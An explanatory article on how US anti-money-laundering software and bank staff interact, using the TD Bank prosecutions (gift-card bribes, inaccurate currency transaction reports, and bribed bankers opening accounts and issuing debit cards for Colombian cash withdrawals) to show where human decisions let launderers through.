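# Bribed bank staff and automated anti-money-laundering controls

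## How automated anti-money-laundering controls work and where people decide

Money laundering means moving or disguising criminal proceeds to hide where they came from or who owns them. Much of it runs through banks, because large amounts of cash are of limited use until they are deposited and can be wired elsewhere. Estimates of the total are rough, but officials at the UN Office on Drugs and Crime have put it at 2.1 to 4% of the world economy, a range repeated in *Fighting Money Laundering with Statistics and Machine Learning* (2022).

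The Bank Secrecy Act of 1970, as amended, requires US banks to watch for money laundering. Each bank must have written policies and controls, a responsible officer, staff training, an independent audit and checks on its customers. Large banks do much of the monitoring with software, called a transaction monitoring system, that tests payments against rules and flags those that match. Doing this by hand would be impractical at a bank the size of TD Bank's US arm, the subject of the largest case below, which has more than 10 million customers.

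Bank staff still open accounts, enter the data, lift blocks and judge what the software has flagged, and launderers have sometimes paid them to help. A bank employee who knowingly helps launderers is an insider, whether or not anyone proves a bribe.

### One customer and a $12,000 deposit

Suppose a man opens an account for a small import company and later deposits $12,000 in cash. That sum is realistic, since the IRS, the US tax authority, says the median cash amounts in the currency reports its criminal investigators used ranged from $12,000 to $12,543.

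When a customer opens a company account at a branch, a banker looks at the customer and their passport, asks what the company sells, and types the answers into the account file. Software then checks that the required fields are filled in and typically compares the names with sanctions lists. For a company, the bank must also identify everyone who owns 25% or more of it and one person with significant responsibility for running it, according to the National Law Review's *FinCEN's Proposed CDD Rule*. The bank collects each person's name, date of birth, address and identification number, according to Holland & Knight's *FinCEN Proposes Changes To Customer Due Diligence Requirements For Financial Institutions* (2026).

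The bank has to verify that these people are who they claim to be, but it may take the customer's word that they own the company unless some fact casts doubt on it. So a nominee, a person whose name is on an account or company that someone else controls, can pass these checks with a genuine passport. So can a shell company, which has no real business and is used to hold accounts or hide owners. The banker who meets the nominee is best placed to notice anything odd about the person or their story.

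Since February 2026 the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the Treasury bureau that administers the Act, has let banks skip the ownership check when an existing company customer opens another account, unless new facts or the bank's own risk procedures call for one. A November 2026 proposal would write this into the regulation. The change saves a lot of repeated paperwork, but the bank may have to rely on one banker's first check of a company for every account the company opens afterwards.

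When a customer deposits cash, the teller counts it and keys in the amount, and the software adds it to any other cash that has moved through the account that day. If the daily total exceeds $10,000, the bank must file a currency transaction report (CTR) with FinCEN within 15 days. Two deposits of $6,000 on the same day would therefore require a report. Because the report is due whether or not anything looks wrong, the volume is large. FinCEN received 21.5 million CTRs in fiscal year 2025, according to its *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026).

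A CTR has to name the conductor, the person who physically carries out the cash transaction, who may not be the account holder. Software can copy the account holder's details from the file, as TD Bank's did, but it cannot identify the person at the counter, so the teller has to. If the importer sends a courier with the cash and the teller leaves the pre-filled name unchanged, the report is filed on time and complete but names the wrong person.

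The $10,000 reporting threshold has local exceptions and may change. Certain money services businesses near the Mexican border must report cash transactions of $1,000 or more, under an order described in the National Law Review's *FinCEN Reissues Geographic Targeting Order for Money Services Businesses*. The Treasury is considering higher reporting thresholds for banks, according to PYMNTS's *Treasury Rethinks AML Rules for Banks That Know Their Customers* (2026). If the threshold rose above the amount of the importer's deposit, the deposit would no longer require a CTR.

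### From scenario to alert

The monitoring system works separately from the CTR. It checks payments against scenarios, each of which is one rule, such as a cash threshold over a set number of days. When activity matches a scenario, the system generates an alert for a person or another program to judge. The Department of Justice's *Statement Of Facts*, which TD Bank accepted as true when it pleaded guilty in October 2024, gives the clearest public account of how this works. TD had about 40 scenarios in the United States. Two of them, written for wires in personal accounts, flagged more than $10,000 in deposits or $9,000 in transfers within five days.

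A single $12,000 deposit from an importer might well match none of the monitoring system's scenarios. If he deposited the same amount every morning for two weeks, a cash scenario should catch him, provided the bank has one switched on. Managers decide which scenarios to switch on, which payments the system monitors, and where to set the thresholds (TD's system monitored about 8% of transactions by number). A bank can test those choices by having analysts review activity just below each threshold. If a certain share of those cases should have been reported, the bank considers lowering the threshold.

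Amounts just under $10,000 need similar care. Customers who want to avoid a CTR split their cash into smaller deposits, a practice known as structuring, but many shops take in $9,000 on a good day. BRG's *FinCEN Clarifies SAR Filing Expectations* (2025) summarises October 2025 guidance, which confirms that a bank need not report a customer merely because an amount is close to $10,000. There has to be some sign of evasion, and a person usually has to judge whether there is one.

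Branch staff can also report unusual activity to the bank's own investigators through an internal referral, which TD called an unusual transaction referral. These referrals can describe behavior that payment data leaves out, such as a customer refusing to show identification or a stranger repeatedly making deposits into other people's accounts, when the transactions themselves look normal. The Department of Justice observes that without such referrals, TD's investigators would have had difficulty learning of this kind of conduct.

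### The review, the report and the account

An alert on the importer goes to an analyst, who opens the importer's file and compares the deposits with what the company is supposed to do. By then, the software has gathered the payments and may have ranked the alert. *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* (2026) lists three possible outcomes: the analyst can explain the activity and close the alert, keep the customer under watch, or escalate the matter into a case. Some systems now add a language model that drafts an explanation or sorts the queue of alerts.

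If the case still looks suspicious after investigation, the bank files a suspicious activity report (SAR), a confidential report to the authorities on suspected criminal activity. The bank usually has 30 days from detection to file. Software can fill in the transaction details, but someone at the bank has to decide that the activity is suspicious and explain why.

A SAR does not by itself close the account. People decide separately, and sometimes slowly, whether to keep, restrict or drop the importer. At TD between 2018 and 2021, it took nearly four months on average to close an account after deciding to do so. Software may have acted sooner by freezing a debit card or holding a payment, but an employee with the right access can unfreeze the card or release the payment.

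### Four kinds of human act

Four different things that people do in this process matter for the cases that follow, and "human in the loop" blurs them.

The most routine role for staff is supplying facts. The teller records who is conducting the transaction, and the banker enters an address or a line of business. The software then treats these entries as true. Staff also supply facts through internal referrals, and a teller can withhold those facts just by never sending one.

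A banker who vouches for a customer does more than enter data. The banker stakes their own reputation on the claims that the customer was present, that the passport is theirs, and that the company does business. A later reviewer who finds a properly opened account will tend to assume that a colleague has already asked the awkward questions.

Lifting a block means overriding an action the software has already taken, such as a card freeze. Judging an alert means deciding whether a flag warrants further action. Deciding whether to keep or close a suspect account is a similar judgment.

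Only lifting a block and judging an alert are exception handling in the strict sense, because an exception handler decides what happens to an item that software has stopped or cannot settle. When a banker supplies a false fact or vouches for a nominee, there is no such item yet, and there never will be if the lie is convincing enough.

The point at which a bribed employee intervenes affects what an investigator can find afterwards. If the employee handles exceptions, the log should already show, for example, that the system raised an alert at 10:14 and that a named analyst closed it. A false entry at account opening produces no alert or override, so the account looks like any other until someone checks it against sources outside the bank. The point of intervention also affects whom a launderer would need to pay, since alert analysts usually work in a back office he never visits, while the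 teller is at the counter every day.

### How many alerts, and how many are false

Official statistics cover the reports filed at the end of the process much better than the steps in the middle. FinCEN counted 4.8 million SARs from all kinds of filer in fiscal year 2025, up from 4.3 million three years earlier. Forvis Mazars' *Suspicious Activity Report (SAR) Filings Hit Record in 2025* (2026) gives 4.105 million for the calendar year, including 2.193 million from banks, savings associations and credit unions. The three-month difference between the reporting years seems too small to explain the gap between the two totals. Ten institutions filed about 45% of all reports in fiscal year 2024, according to FinCEN's *Year in Review for FY 2024*.

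Regulators do not appear to publish a count of alerts. FinCEN took a step toward one in 2020, when it proposed to estimate how many cases an institution must review to produce a given number of SARs, as Crowell & Moring's *FinCEN's Suspicious Activity Report Renewal Notice Seeks Public Comment* describes. *Hybrid Quantum Algorithms for Trade Surveillance Analytics* (2026), a preprint on detection models, cites industry estimates that more than 95% of alerts are false. If that were right, and if each of the 2.193 million reports from banks and credit unions had begun with one alert, those institutions would review more than 40 million alerts a year. This figure is only an order of magnitude, since some reports start from referrals and one report can cover many alerts.

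The 95% figure for false alerts dates from at least 2021, when *Anti-Money Laundering Alert Optimization Using Machine Learning with Graphs* quoted a range of 95 to 98%. *Fighting Money Laundering with Statistics and Machine Learning* said that it could exceed 98%. Both took the number from other publications. There is little dispute that simple rules produce many false alerts, and *Tracking financial crime through code and law* (2025), a review of the research, reaches the same conclusion. The exact share is much less certain and depends on the system. *Detection, Attribution, Narration* (2026) describes software for spotting money mules, people who pass criminal money through their own accounts, in which the share of alerts worth pursuing rose from 61% to 89%. That was one live deployment over one month, with three analysts, so it is weak evidence about banks in general, but it does show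 that the share of false alerts can be well below 95%.

An alert generally counts as false because an analyst decided it was, so the number of false alerts would also include any that a bribed analyst wrongly dismissed.

A high false-alert rate also makes that analyst's corrupt dismissals harder to detect. Suppose an analyst handles 1,000 alerts a year, of which 50 are genuine, and a launderer pays to have five of the 50 dismissed. An honest analyst with perfect judgement would dismiss 950 alerts and the bribed one dismisses 955, so only one in 191 of the bribed analyst's dismissals is corrupt. A supervisor who rereads a random 5% of them has less than a one-in-four chance of drawing any of the five. If one does come up, it will look like a tired analyst's mistake, because 19 of every 20 alerts are harmless.

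With an 89% yield, the honest analyst dismisses 110 alerts and the bribed one 115. One in 23 of the bribed analyst's dismissals is then corrupt, and a supervisor could reread them all. Better software can therefore make bribery easier to find, even if nobody designed it for that purpose, though the gain may be modest. The triage model in *Anti-Money Laundering Alert Optimization Using Machine Learning with Graphs* removed 80% of false alerts on real bank data while keeping more than 90% of the genuine ones. If it were applied to the 1,000 alerts above, about four in five of the remaining alerts would still be false.

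Written reasons also help supervisors. Morrison Foerster's *FinCEN Streamlines SAR Guidance* reports that the October 2025 guidance says banks need not document a decision not to file a SAR, whereas earlier guidance had encouraged them to. Banks can still keep such notes, and many probably will, but a bank that stops will have less information when it needs to know why an analyst let a customer through.

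### What counts as bribing a bank employee

The alert file alone will rarely settle whether an employee dismissed an alert corruptly, because that depends legally on what the employee received and why. Under 18 U.S.C. § 215, it is a federal crime to "corruptly" give, offer or promise "anything of value" to a bank's officer, director, employee, agent or attorney, intending to influence or reward that person in connection with any business or transaction of the bank. It is also a crime for the employee to corruptly ask for, accept or agree to accept such a thing.

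This wording is broad. A gift card counts as a thing of value. The law covers a reward after the event as well as an inducement before it, and an offer is enough even if the employee turns it down. The text does not require that the bank lose money. Until 1984 the law was much narrower and dealt with payments for procuring loans and similar credit, which is why the Ninth Circuit's model jury instruction is still titled *10.10 Receiving Commissions or Gifts for Procuring Loans*.

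The maximum penalty is 30 years in prison and a fine of $1 million or three times the value of the bribe, whichever is greater. For a bribe worth $1,000 or less, the maximum prison term is one year, regardless of how much money the bribe helped to move.

Negligence falls outside the section. A teller who leaves the pre-filled name on a currency transaction report out of habit, or because there is a queue, has filed a false report and may have broken bank policy, but this is not bribery because there was no corrupt exchange for something of value.

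Sales pressure is harder to distinguish from bribery in practice, because the banker is also paid. A banker whose bonus depends on new accounts has a reason not to look closely at the import company, which helps the launderer. But the bank pays the bonus, and section 215 exempts genuine salary, wages, fees and other compensation paid in the usual course of business.

Some employees knowingly help a customer launder money with no payment on record. They are insiders and may be guilty of money laundering or conspiracy, which are separate crimes from bribery. Their motive might be friendship, fear or a manager's approval. It might also be cash that investigators never traced, so the lack of a bribery charge is poor evidence that nobody paid them.

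## TD Bank: gift cards and $474 million in cash

Da Ying Sze, who laundered money through TD Bank and was known to branch employees as David, pleaded guilty in February 2022 to bribing bank employees, running an unlicensed money transmitting business and taking part in a $653 million money laundering conspiracy, according to the IRS's *Queens man admits orchestrating $653 million money laundering conspiracy* (2022). Bloomberg Law's *The Criminal Money Laundering Scams That Cost TD Bank Billions* (2025) says he owned a garment company in a Queens warehouse. Federal agents watched him for months, and one day in the spring of 2021 they saw him carry bags of money out of the warehouse and drive to a bank to deposit it.

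Most of the money had gone through TD by then. Between January 2018 and February 2021, David and his associates moved about $474 million through TD branches in New Jersey, New York, Pennsylvania, Maine and Florida. He had tried many banks and favored TD because, by his own account, its policies and procedures were by far the most permissive.

Over the same period, David gave TD's branch staff more than $57,000 in retail gift cards. He said he wanted to make sure they kept processing his transactions.

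### Cash in, checks out

David kept his name off the accounts. Nominees set up shell companies and opened accounts for them at TD, and the network also used older accounts with no history of suspicious activity. Some of the accounts were personal, and David told TD employees that he put business transactions through them because the fees were lower.

David would bring cash to a branch, often with the nominee, and a teller would deposit it in the nominee's account. He then immediately moved the money out by wire or official check. A bank draws an official check on its own funds, so the recipient can expect it to clear, and the check doesn't show that the money was deposited as cash.

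The Department of Justice reproduces a surveillance photograph of one such visit, on July 21, 2020. It shows David at the counter of a midtown New York branch with $372,000 in cash, while the account holder sits in the background and takes no part. David put through another $290,000 at a different TD branch that day, and bought 14 official checks in all.

FinCEN's *Consent Order Imposing Civil Money Penalty* (2024) adds many details. TD neither admitted nor denied the facts that appear only in that order, so they are slightly weaker evidence than the facts it accepted in its guilty plea. According to FinCEN, the network deposited cash from drug sales and other crimes at about 100 TD branches and sent some of it to places such as Hong Kong.

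FinCEN also describes how TD, until April 2021, let customers exchange cash for official checks without first depositing it in an account, so the transactions never appeared on their account statements. TD filed no SAR on more than $125 million in cash that David's network used to buy official checks.

The customers behind these transactions claimed to run clothing or textile businesses, which do not usually take in much cash. Their deposits grew during the COVID-19 pandemic, when most cash-heavy businesses were taking in far less.

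### The name missing from 564 reports

TD did file CTRs on David's cash. The trouble was that they almost never named him.

TD's training materials told staff to identify the person conducting the transaction, but employees regularly left the form as the software had pre-filled it, with only the account holder's details. The report on the $372,000 transaction listed the shell companies and their nominee owners as conducting transactions on their own behalf.

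TD filed hundreds of CTRs on accounts linked to the network, and only 20 contained any sign of David. The bank admitted to 564 materially inaccurate reports between June 2019 and February 2021, covering $412,876,589, an average of about $732,000 per report. A single report could cover a day's transactions at many branches. One example from FinCEN lists 29 locations and more than $3 million in cash.

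The reports left out David's name, which was the main thing the accounts had in common. Had they included it, an investigator searching for him would have found one man depositing cash for a string of unrelated companies. Because they named the nominees instead, the deposits seemed to come from separate businesses that handled a lot of cash. FinCEN says the errors misled investigators, who spent time on the wrong people.

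Many employees left him out even though they knew who he was. Some later said they thought they did not have to name the person making the transaction if the account holder was also present. FinCEN's instructions clearly say otherwise, but the mistake is plausible when the form arrives already filled in and the account holder is sitting a few feet away.

That explanation is incomplete. Many times the account holder was not in the branch, and at least once an employee accepted a photo of the account holder's identification on David's phone. Some of the few reports that named David gave the driver's license number of one of his associates.

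The software would not have detected any of this. TD learned in 2019 that its CTR application did not check whether staff had entered an identifier, such as a Social Security number, and still had not fixed the problem in 2021. Fixing it would have done little to stop David, because a nominee's genuine number would have passed the check.

### Wilfredo Aquino

According to the IRS's *TD Bank insider pleads guilty to facilitating $2m in money laundering* (2026), the network laundered more money through TD's Midtown Manhattan branch than through any other, and Wilfredo Aquino, the assistant manager, processed more of the network's transactions than anyone else there. Between 2019 and February 2021, he processed about 1,680 official checks for the network, worth more than $92 million. That is roughly three checks every working day, averaging about $55,000 each.

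Nearly all of these checks came with a cash deposit large enough to require a CTR. Aquino knew David was making the deposits but never named him as the conductor.

Aquino is unlikely to have left David's name out because he was confused about the form. He knew that TD had closed other accounts linked to David for suspicious activity, and a colleague warned him that David's activity "looks like money laundering." He had also received regular training on TD's anti-money-laundering and anti-bribery policies, according to a case summary by the law firm Willkie (2026). In February 2021, he handled three more cash transactions for David in a third party's account, totaling almost $2 million, and again left David's name out.

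David gave Aquino more than $11,000 in gift cards, some of them for those three transactions. Aquino pleaded guilty in January 2026 to conspiring to launder monetary instruments, which carries a maximum of 20 years in prison. In July 2026 a judge sentenced him to 46 months, according to the IRS's *Two TD bank insiders sentenced to prison for facilitating money laundering, fraud* (2026).

The gift cards cost David very little compared with the money he moved. His gift cards to all TD staff came to about 12 cents for every $1,000 he moved through the bank. Aquino received gift cards at about the same rate for the checks he processed, so he handled about a fifth of the money and received about a fifth of the gift cards. This may be a coincidence, since both gift card totals are minimums, but it looks more like tipping in proportion to the work than paying extra for one indispensable insider.

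### TD's monitoring gaps and flat budget

David's money moved through a bank that monitored few of its transactions. Between January 2018 and April 2024, TD's monitoring system left out 92% of transactions by number and 74% by value, or 14.6 billion transactions worth more than $18.3 trillion. It excluded all domestic ACH payments (the electronic transfers behind most direct deposits and automatic bill payments), most checks, and transfers between accounts at TD. Many of these payments were low-risk, but TD did not systematically review the decision to exclude them. In 2012, employees proposed monitoring ACH payments, and an executive rejected the proposal. Another employee raised the gap in 2019 and 2020, also without success.

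David brought cash to the bank, so these alarming figures explain less of his success than a narrower gap does. Around 2011, TD switched off several scenarios for detecting large cash activity by businesses. Managers intended to test them, adjust the thresholds and switch them back on, but the scenarios stayed off until late 2022, after David had pleaded guilty.

The Department of Justice calculates that one of these scenarios would have raised 271 additional alerts on business accounts that David's network controlled. FinCEN also found faults in scenarios that were running. Those for cash purchases of official checks raised no alerts on purchases above a certain value.

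From at least 2014 until late 2022, TD added no new scenarios and made no substantive changes to the existing ones, apart from removing at least nine. FinCEN gives a slightly different chronology, in which TD added a dozen scenarios between 2013 and 2015, but these dealt with matters such as terrorist financing, foreign currency and high-risk countries. Between 2018 and 2022, TD tested the thresholds of one of its roughly 40 US scenarios. It had no scenario for a sudden change in a customer's behavior, and it applied the same thresholds to a Fortune 500 company as to a one-person business.

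In August 2020, TD began checking personal payments on Zelle, a service that lets people send money to each other by phone, with its two scenarios for personal wires. These flagged only sums of roughly $10,000 or more within five days. TD capped a customer's Zelle payments at $10,000 over 30 days, so customers effectively could not send enough to be flagged. TD's staff nevertheless told its regulator in 2021 that the bank was monitoring Zelle.

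Much of this resulted from TD's limits on spending. Its executives expected every department to keep its budget flat from year to year, a policy they called the "flat cost paradigm." TD spent less on its US anti-money-laundering program in fiscal year 2021 than in 2018, while the US bank's profits rose by about 26%. The chief anti-money-laundering officer acknowledged a "historical underspend" in a 2019 email, but the budget stayed about the same. FinCEN says TD knowingly spent an order of magnitude less than its peers.

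A flat budget discourages a bank from improving its scenarios, because better scenarios may produce more alerts for staff to review. In August 2019, managers looking for savings postponed a project to develop new US scenarios, partly because it would mean "a lot of work effort." In an October 2021 chat, one of the bank's anti-money-laundering staff said criminals saw TD as an "easy target."

Another 271 alerts might have helped stop David. An analyst who opened the file of a small clothing company and found millions of dollars in cash would have had good reason to file a SAR. But the alerts would have pointed to the nominees' accounts, not to David at the counter. Early alerts would also have had to wait, because TD had a backlog of more than 70,000 alerts in 2018 and did not get it under control until 2020.

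A bigger reason for doubt is that TD's investigators already knew about the network, because branch staff had been telling them.

### The staff who objected

In January 2020, a branch employee sent an internal referral about a group depositing extremely large amounts of cash and "possible laundering money." In September, another employee wrote in capital letters that a customer was depositing a lot of cash every day. In November, a third reported being uncomfortable handling such suspicious deposits.

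Branch managers also complained. In August 2020, one emailed another that the other branch really needed to "shut this down." Late that year, a manager begged his regional managers to act because his tellers no longer felt comfortable with the transactions. In February 2021, an employee saw that the network had bought more than $1 million in official checks with cash in a single day and asked how that was not money laundering. A back-office colleague replied, "oh it 100% is."

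The Department of Justice says that suspicious transactions at the branches far outnumbered referrals, and the staff who handled the $372,000 deposit in the photograph did not report it. Still, the investigators received enough referrals that they should have known what was happening.

Employees knew about the network. In July 2020, one of those who processed referrals described it as "a thorn in our side." The team had too few people, partly because of the flat budget, and processed each referral slowly by hand, so backlogs were common. It tried to reduce the number of referrals it received.

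In August 2020, a senior manager approved a procedure that let the team tell branches to stop sending referrals about particular customers unless the activity changed or went on for more than 60 days. The procedure contradicted TD's own policy. Several branches received this instruction about David's network. FinCEN describes a longer pause, in which a manager told branch staff they didn't have to send referrals about members of the network for the next six months because investigators were already looking into them.

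If investigators are acting on the first referral about a customer, the twentieth probably adds little. But David was still coming in with cash, and the referrals were the investigators' best chance of learning that one man was using other people's accounts, since the CTRs left him out. The instruction also led several employees to conclude that the bank knew about the activity and was willing to accept the risk.

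TD did not always make good use of the referrals that did get through. One from May 2020 clearly identified two members of the network working together at several branches and cash machines. When TD's investigators wrote the corresponding SAR, they did not explain this clearly or name both people as its subjects.

TD had another chance to notice the network in its internal reports, which ranked customers and branches by cash and official check activity. The February 2020 report showed that two of David's companies had bought $8.5 million in official checks, the highest totals at two branches, and had paid for $8.3 million of them in cash. FinCEN says that one clothing company in the 2020 reports was putting through $8 million to $20 million in cash each quarter, and that an analyst had highlighted it.

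Only the executive legally responsible for the bank's compliance with the Bank Secrecy Act received these reports. She said she had not read them carefully because she assumed, wrongly, that other executives were receiving them too. According to FinCEN, her only comment was to ask for the report quarterly instead of monthly, supposedly to give a better view of trends.

TD eventually filed SARs on about 70% of the network's suspicious activity, many of them late. FinCEN found that only six listed David as a subject, and those six covered less than 10% of his activity. Investigators later told TD that David was conducting the transactions, but the bank did not correct its SARs for almost two years.

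Accounts belonging to David's network and to a separate network that withdrew cash in Colombia moved another $168 million after TD had decided to close them.

### How much did the gift cards add?

Adeyemo (2024), in *Remarks by Deputy Secretary of the Treasury Wally Adeyemo at Press Conference*, said that TD tellers took gift cards in exchange for filing false or misleading reports. This goes further than the facts TD admitted, in which David gave staff gift cards so that they would keep processing his transactions, and the missing names resulted from a habit that the pre-filled form encouraged.

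Adeyemo's version fits Aquino well, since he knew what David was doing, left David's name out every time and accepted gift cards for his help. It is much less clear that it fits everyone else. Dozens of employees at numerous branches filed the inaccurate reports, and the Department of Justice does not say how many of them received gift cards or how many left David out because of them. Even if all $92 million of Aquino's checks fell under inaccurate reports, more than three-quarters of the money in those reports would not have involved him.

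FinCEN dates the $57,000 in gift cards to 2020 and 2021, but the inaccurate reports began in June 2019. If David started giving out cards in 2020, staff had left his name off reports for at least six months before receiving any cards. However, the Department of Justice says he distributed them throughout the scheme, so FinCEN's dates may only reflect the cards that investigators could trace.

The low value of the gift cards is another reason to doubt that they bought a false report each time. Edward Low, another TD employee, took at least $26,700 in bribes in 2021 for stealing customers' information and helping outsiders rob their accounts, according to the IRS. The fraud at TD came to about $485,000, so Low received about $55 for every $1,000, more than 450 times David's rate of 12 cents. The comparison is loose, and fraud against customers is riskier for an employee than processing a deposit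 because the victims are likely to complain. Even so, 12 cents per $1,000 seems very little for knowingly committing a crime. The gift cards seem more plausible as a way to keep staff friendly toward a demanding customer.

Another group, posing as jewelry and precious metals dealers, moved about $123 million through TD between 2021 and 2023 with no known help from an insider.

However, David needed a teller to accept his cash on every visit, and any of them could have refused, sent a referral or typed in his name. By late 2020 tellers at some branches were openly unhappy about serving him. Gift cards probably made it more awkward to turn him away, and may have persuaded some employees not to send a referral. Nobody can count the referrals that employees decided not to send, so this effect could be larger than it appears from the records.

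The gift cards probably helped David keep exploiting weaknesses that TD already had. The form, the poor training and the missing scenarios would have produced many of the same failures even if he had never given anyone a card. The bribes probably mattered most at Aquino's branch, where an assistant manager carried on after a colleague's warning and after TD had closed related accounts. If the assistant manager had filled in the form honestly, David's name would have appeared on reports covering tens of millions of dollars. Those reports might not have led anyone to act sooner, since the 20 reports that did contain some sign of David were evidently not enough to stop him.

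### Guilty pleas and penalties

TD Bank and its US parent, TD Bank US Holding Company, pleaded guilty on October 10, 2024. The bank admitted to a single conspiracy to fail to maintain an adequate anti-money-laundering program, fail to file accurate CTRs, and launder money. The parent faced two counts in the Department of Justice's *Information* (2024), the charging document, for causing the program and CTR failures.

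In the Department of Justice's *Plea Agreement* (2024), the parent agreed to pay a criminal penalty of about $1.434 billion. The bank's own fine was only $500,000, but it also agreed to forfeit $452.4 million. The three amounts total about $1.89 billion.

FinCEN imposed a further penalty of $1.3 billion but credited $543 million of what TD was paying to others, leaving $757 million due to the Treasury. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC, 2024), which supervises national banks, imposed $450 million and ordered TD to correct its program. It found that TD had broken rules including the one that requires a bank to identify the person presenting the cash. The Federal Reserve added $123.5 million. After FinCEN's credit, TD owed more than $3 billion in total.

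Prosecutors gave TD a 20% discount on its fine for cooperating, including by reviewing hundreds of hours of surveillance video to find footage that investigators could use. The bank received no credit for self-reporting because it had not come forward, and its cooperation was incomplete. It failed to tell prosecutors about the long-standing gap in its monitoring of ACH and other payments. It also refused requests to keep open certain accounts linked to two of the laundering networks, which investigators presumably wanted to watch. The agreement put the bank under an independent monitor for three years, and its other obligations last about five.

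TD accepted responsibility for what its employees did, so it could not present itself as the victim of a few corrupt tellers. The plea agreement states that the bank "knew" David had conducted the transactions, even though the people who knew him best worked behind the counter.

The plea covered David's scheme as part of the bank's inaccurate CTRs and weak anti-money-laundering program. Prosecutors based the money laundering part of the conspiracy on the conduct of five other employees, who took payments to open and maintain accounts that launderers used to move cash to Colombia.

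## TD Bank: branch staff paid to open accounts and unblock cards

David needed TD's tellers to accept cash. The launderers who paid the other five employees had money in the United States and wanted it as cash in Colombia.

The launderers had accounts opened at TD for shell companies and nominees, paid money in, and got the debit cards to associates in Colombia, who emptied the accounts at cash machines. This avoided an international wire, which would have named a recipient. Launderers made 194,940 withdrawals, totaling more than $39 million, from accounts that the five employees had opened, according to the Department of Justice's *United States of America v. TD Bank US Holding Company* (2024), the charging document against the bank's US parent. The average withdrawal was about $200, an amount a tourist might take out.

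Moving millions of dollars in amounts of $200 requires many cards. One network had up to 46 cards on a single TD business account, so it could withdraw 40 to 50 times the daily limit for a personal account.

Prosecutors call this network MLO-2. Between November 2019 and November 2022, it gathered money at other banks, wired it to about 30 TD checking accounts and immediately withdrew it in Colombia. It moved more than $39 million through TD this way. The total that left the five employees' accounts is also $39 million, but it is a separate count. The two totals probably overlap, because two of the five employees opened accounts for MLO-2, but prosecutors do not say by how much.

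About 70% of the money MLO-2 moved to Colombia came out of TD accounts, and the rest, roughly $17 million, went through accounts elsewhere. TD charged lower fees than its competitors for withdrawals abroad. Some branches accepted screenshots or photocopies of Venezuelan passports, let the network use the same passport for several accounts, and sometimes handed over cards without seeing identification. MLO-2 also paid an employee to get as many cards as possible.

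### What the five employees did

The charging document identifies the five employees only by number and job. One was a financial service representative in New Jersey. The other four worked in Florida, two as retail bankers, one as an assistant branch manager and one as a branch supervisor. Launderers paid them between $50 and $2,500 per account.

An employee would open the account for that money, often without the customer present. Several of the five filled in and signed the tax forms themselves. They were vouching for customers who appeared in the bank's files but whom nobody at the bank had met.

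The employees then replaced cards for the accounts, lifted blocks and answered the launderers' questions, often from TD email addresses. If TD closed an account, they helped open another.

Replacing closed accounts may have been the most useful of these services. TD's anti-money-laundering staff identified some of the customers withdrawing cash in Colombia and reported them to the authorities. But closing an account does little harm to a network that can buy a new one for a few hundred dollars from someone who already knows what it needs.

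### Oscar Marcel Nunez-Flores

The New Jersey employee was almost certainly Oscar Marcel Nunez-Flores, because the job, state and date of arrest match. He was the "sales leader" at TD's branch in Scotch Plains and the main contact for its customers, according to the Department of Justice. Between March 2021 and October 2023, he took bribes to open about 63 accounts with about 628 debit cards. Launderers used the cards to make 121,403 withdrawals in Colombia, close to 130 a day, worth a total of $26.9 million.

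According to the Department of Justice's *TD Bank Insider Pleads Guilty to Facilitating Colombian ATM Money Laundering Scheme*, the insider registered shell companies in New Jersey for the launderers and then opened TD accounts in the companies' names, for about $500 to $2,500. He issued most of the cards himself and shipped some directly to an accomplice in Colombia.

He also opened accounts for companies from farther away. The Department of Justice alleged in its complaint that in April 2022, for example, he opened one for a company registered in Florida and put an associate's name on the paperwork.

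An automated check at account opening probably could not have stopped the companies Nunez-Flores registered, because they existed and would have matched the state's company register. The only real check left was the banker's own questions, and in these cases the banker had created the company.

The number of accounts would not have attracted much attention either, since 63 in 31 months is about two a month, which seems unremarkable for a branch's sales leader. The cards were much stranger, because few small companies need debit cards for ten people, especially ten people who are all in Colombia.

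Williams reports in *Canadian Bank Expects US AML Penalty, Insider Threat Notwithstanding* that when federal agents arrested Nunez-Flores, prosecutors charged him with conspiring to launder $4.2 million in exchange for $20,000 in bribes. By the time he pleaded guilty in January 2026, the amount laundered had grown more than sixfold. A judge was due to sentence him on May 27, 2026, but the Department of Justice does not appear to have announced the result.

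### Leonardo Ayala

Leonardo Ayala started work at TD's branch in Doral, Florida, in February 2023, Banking Dive reported. By June he was taking bribes, according to the Department of Justice's *Former TD Bank Employee Pleads Guilty to Accepting Bribes, Laundering $5.5 Million*, and he bragged about being "tapped in with them Venezuelans."

Ayala issued more than 150 cards on six business accounts that another TD employee had opened in Scotch Plains. Launderers withdrew about $4.7 million with those cards, out of roughly $5.5 million in Ayala's whole case. The Department of Justice does not name that employee, who was presumably Nunez-Flores. If so, the $4.7 million probably appears in both men's totals, and adding them would count it twice.

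The Department of Justice describes how Ayala issued one batch of cards. He was working at the drive-through window when he opened a shell company's account record, and over the next hour he issued 25 debit cards for the account. The cardholders' names and birth dates matched a list in an email. He selected "Mail to Customer," and TD sent all 25 cards to an address in Plainfield, New Jersey, where Nunez-Flores lived. Over the next two months, Ayala and his co-conspirators moved about $519,000 out of the account through ATMs in Colombia, or more than $8,000 a day.

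So Ayala, a junior banker in Florida, could put 25 cards on a New Jersey company's account and send them to New Jersey without needing a colleague or supervisor to agree.

Ayala also unblocked cards that TD had restricted because of suspicious activity. This is the clearest example in these cases of a bribed exception handler, because he reversed restrictions the bank had already imposed. If he had only issued cards, one could argue that the bank's controls had failed to notice the scheme.

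It is unclear how much unblocking cards helped the launderers. Prosecutors gave a count of the cards he issued, but did not say how many he unblocked or how much of his pay was for unblocking. Losing one card would hardly matter to a network with 24 others on the same account. A banker who could lift blocks would have been much more useful if TD restricted many cards at once, or if the launderers feared that it would.

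In June 2026 a judge sentenced Ayala to two years in prison and three years of supervised release, according to the Department of Justice's *TD Bank Insider Sentenced to Prison for Accepting Bribes, Laundering Millions*. He had received a little over $6,000.

### Gerardo Aquino

Kim (2026) reported that Gerardo Aquino, a former TD retail banker in Hollywood, Florida, pleaded guilty on October 6, 2026, to accepting bribes and helping to launder $4.8 million. His case is separate from that of Wilfredo Aquino, the assistant manager who processed David's checks.

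Between April 2022 and November 2023, Gerardo Aquino issued hundreds of debit cards to members of the network and opened 86 personal accounts using one business address in Miami, according to La Opinión's *Empleado bancario de EE.UU. se declara culpable de lavar 4.8 millones* (2026). More than $3 million went to Colombia through those accounts. Aquino received over $8,000 in bribes. A judge is due to sentence him in March 2027.

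Prosecutors alleged in a 2024 complaint that he supplied one associate with 28 cards for $5,600, or $200 each. He allegedly complained to the associate that this was too cheap, saying, "Man, to me, this isn't business." He said other people paid him $500 to $800 per account, according to Banking Dive.

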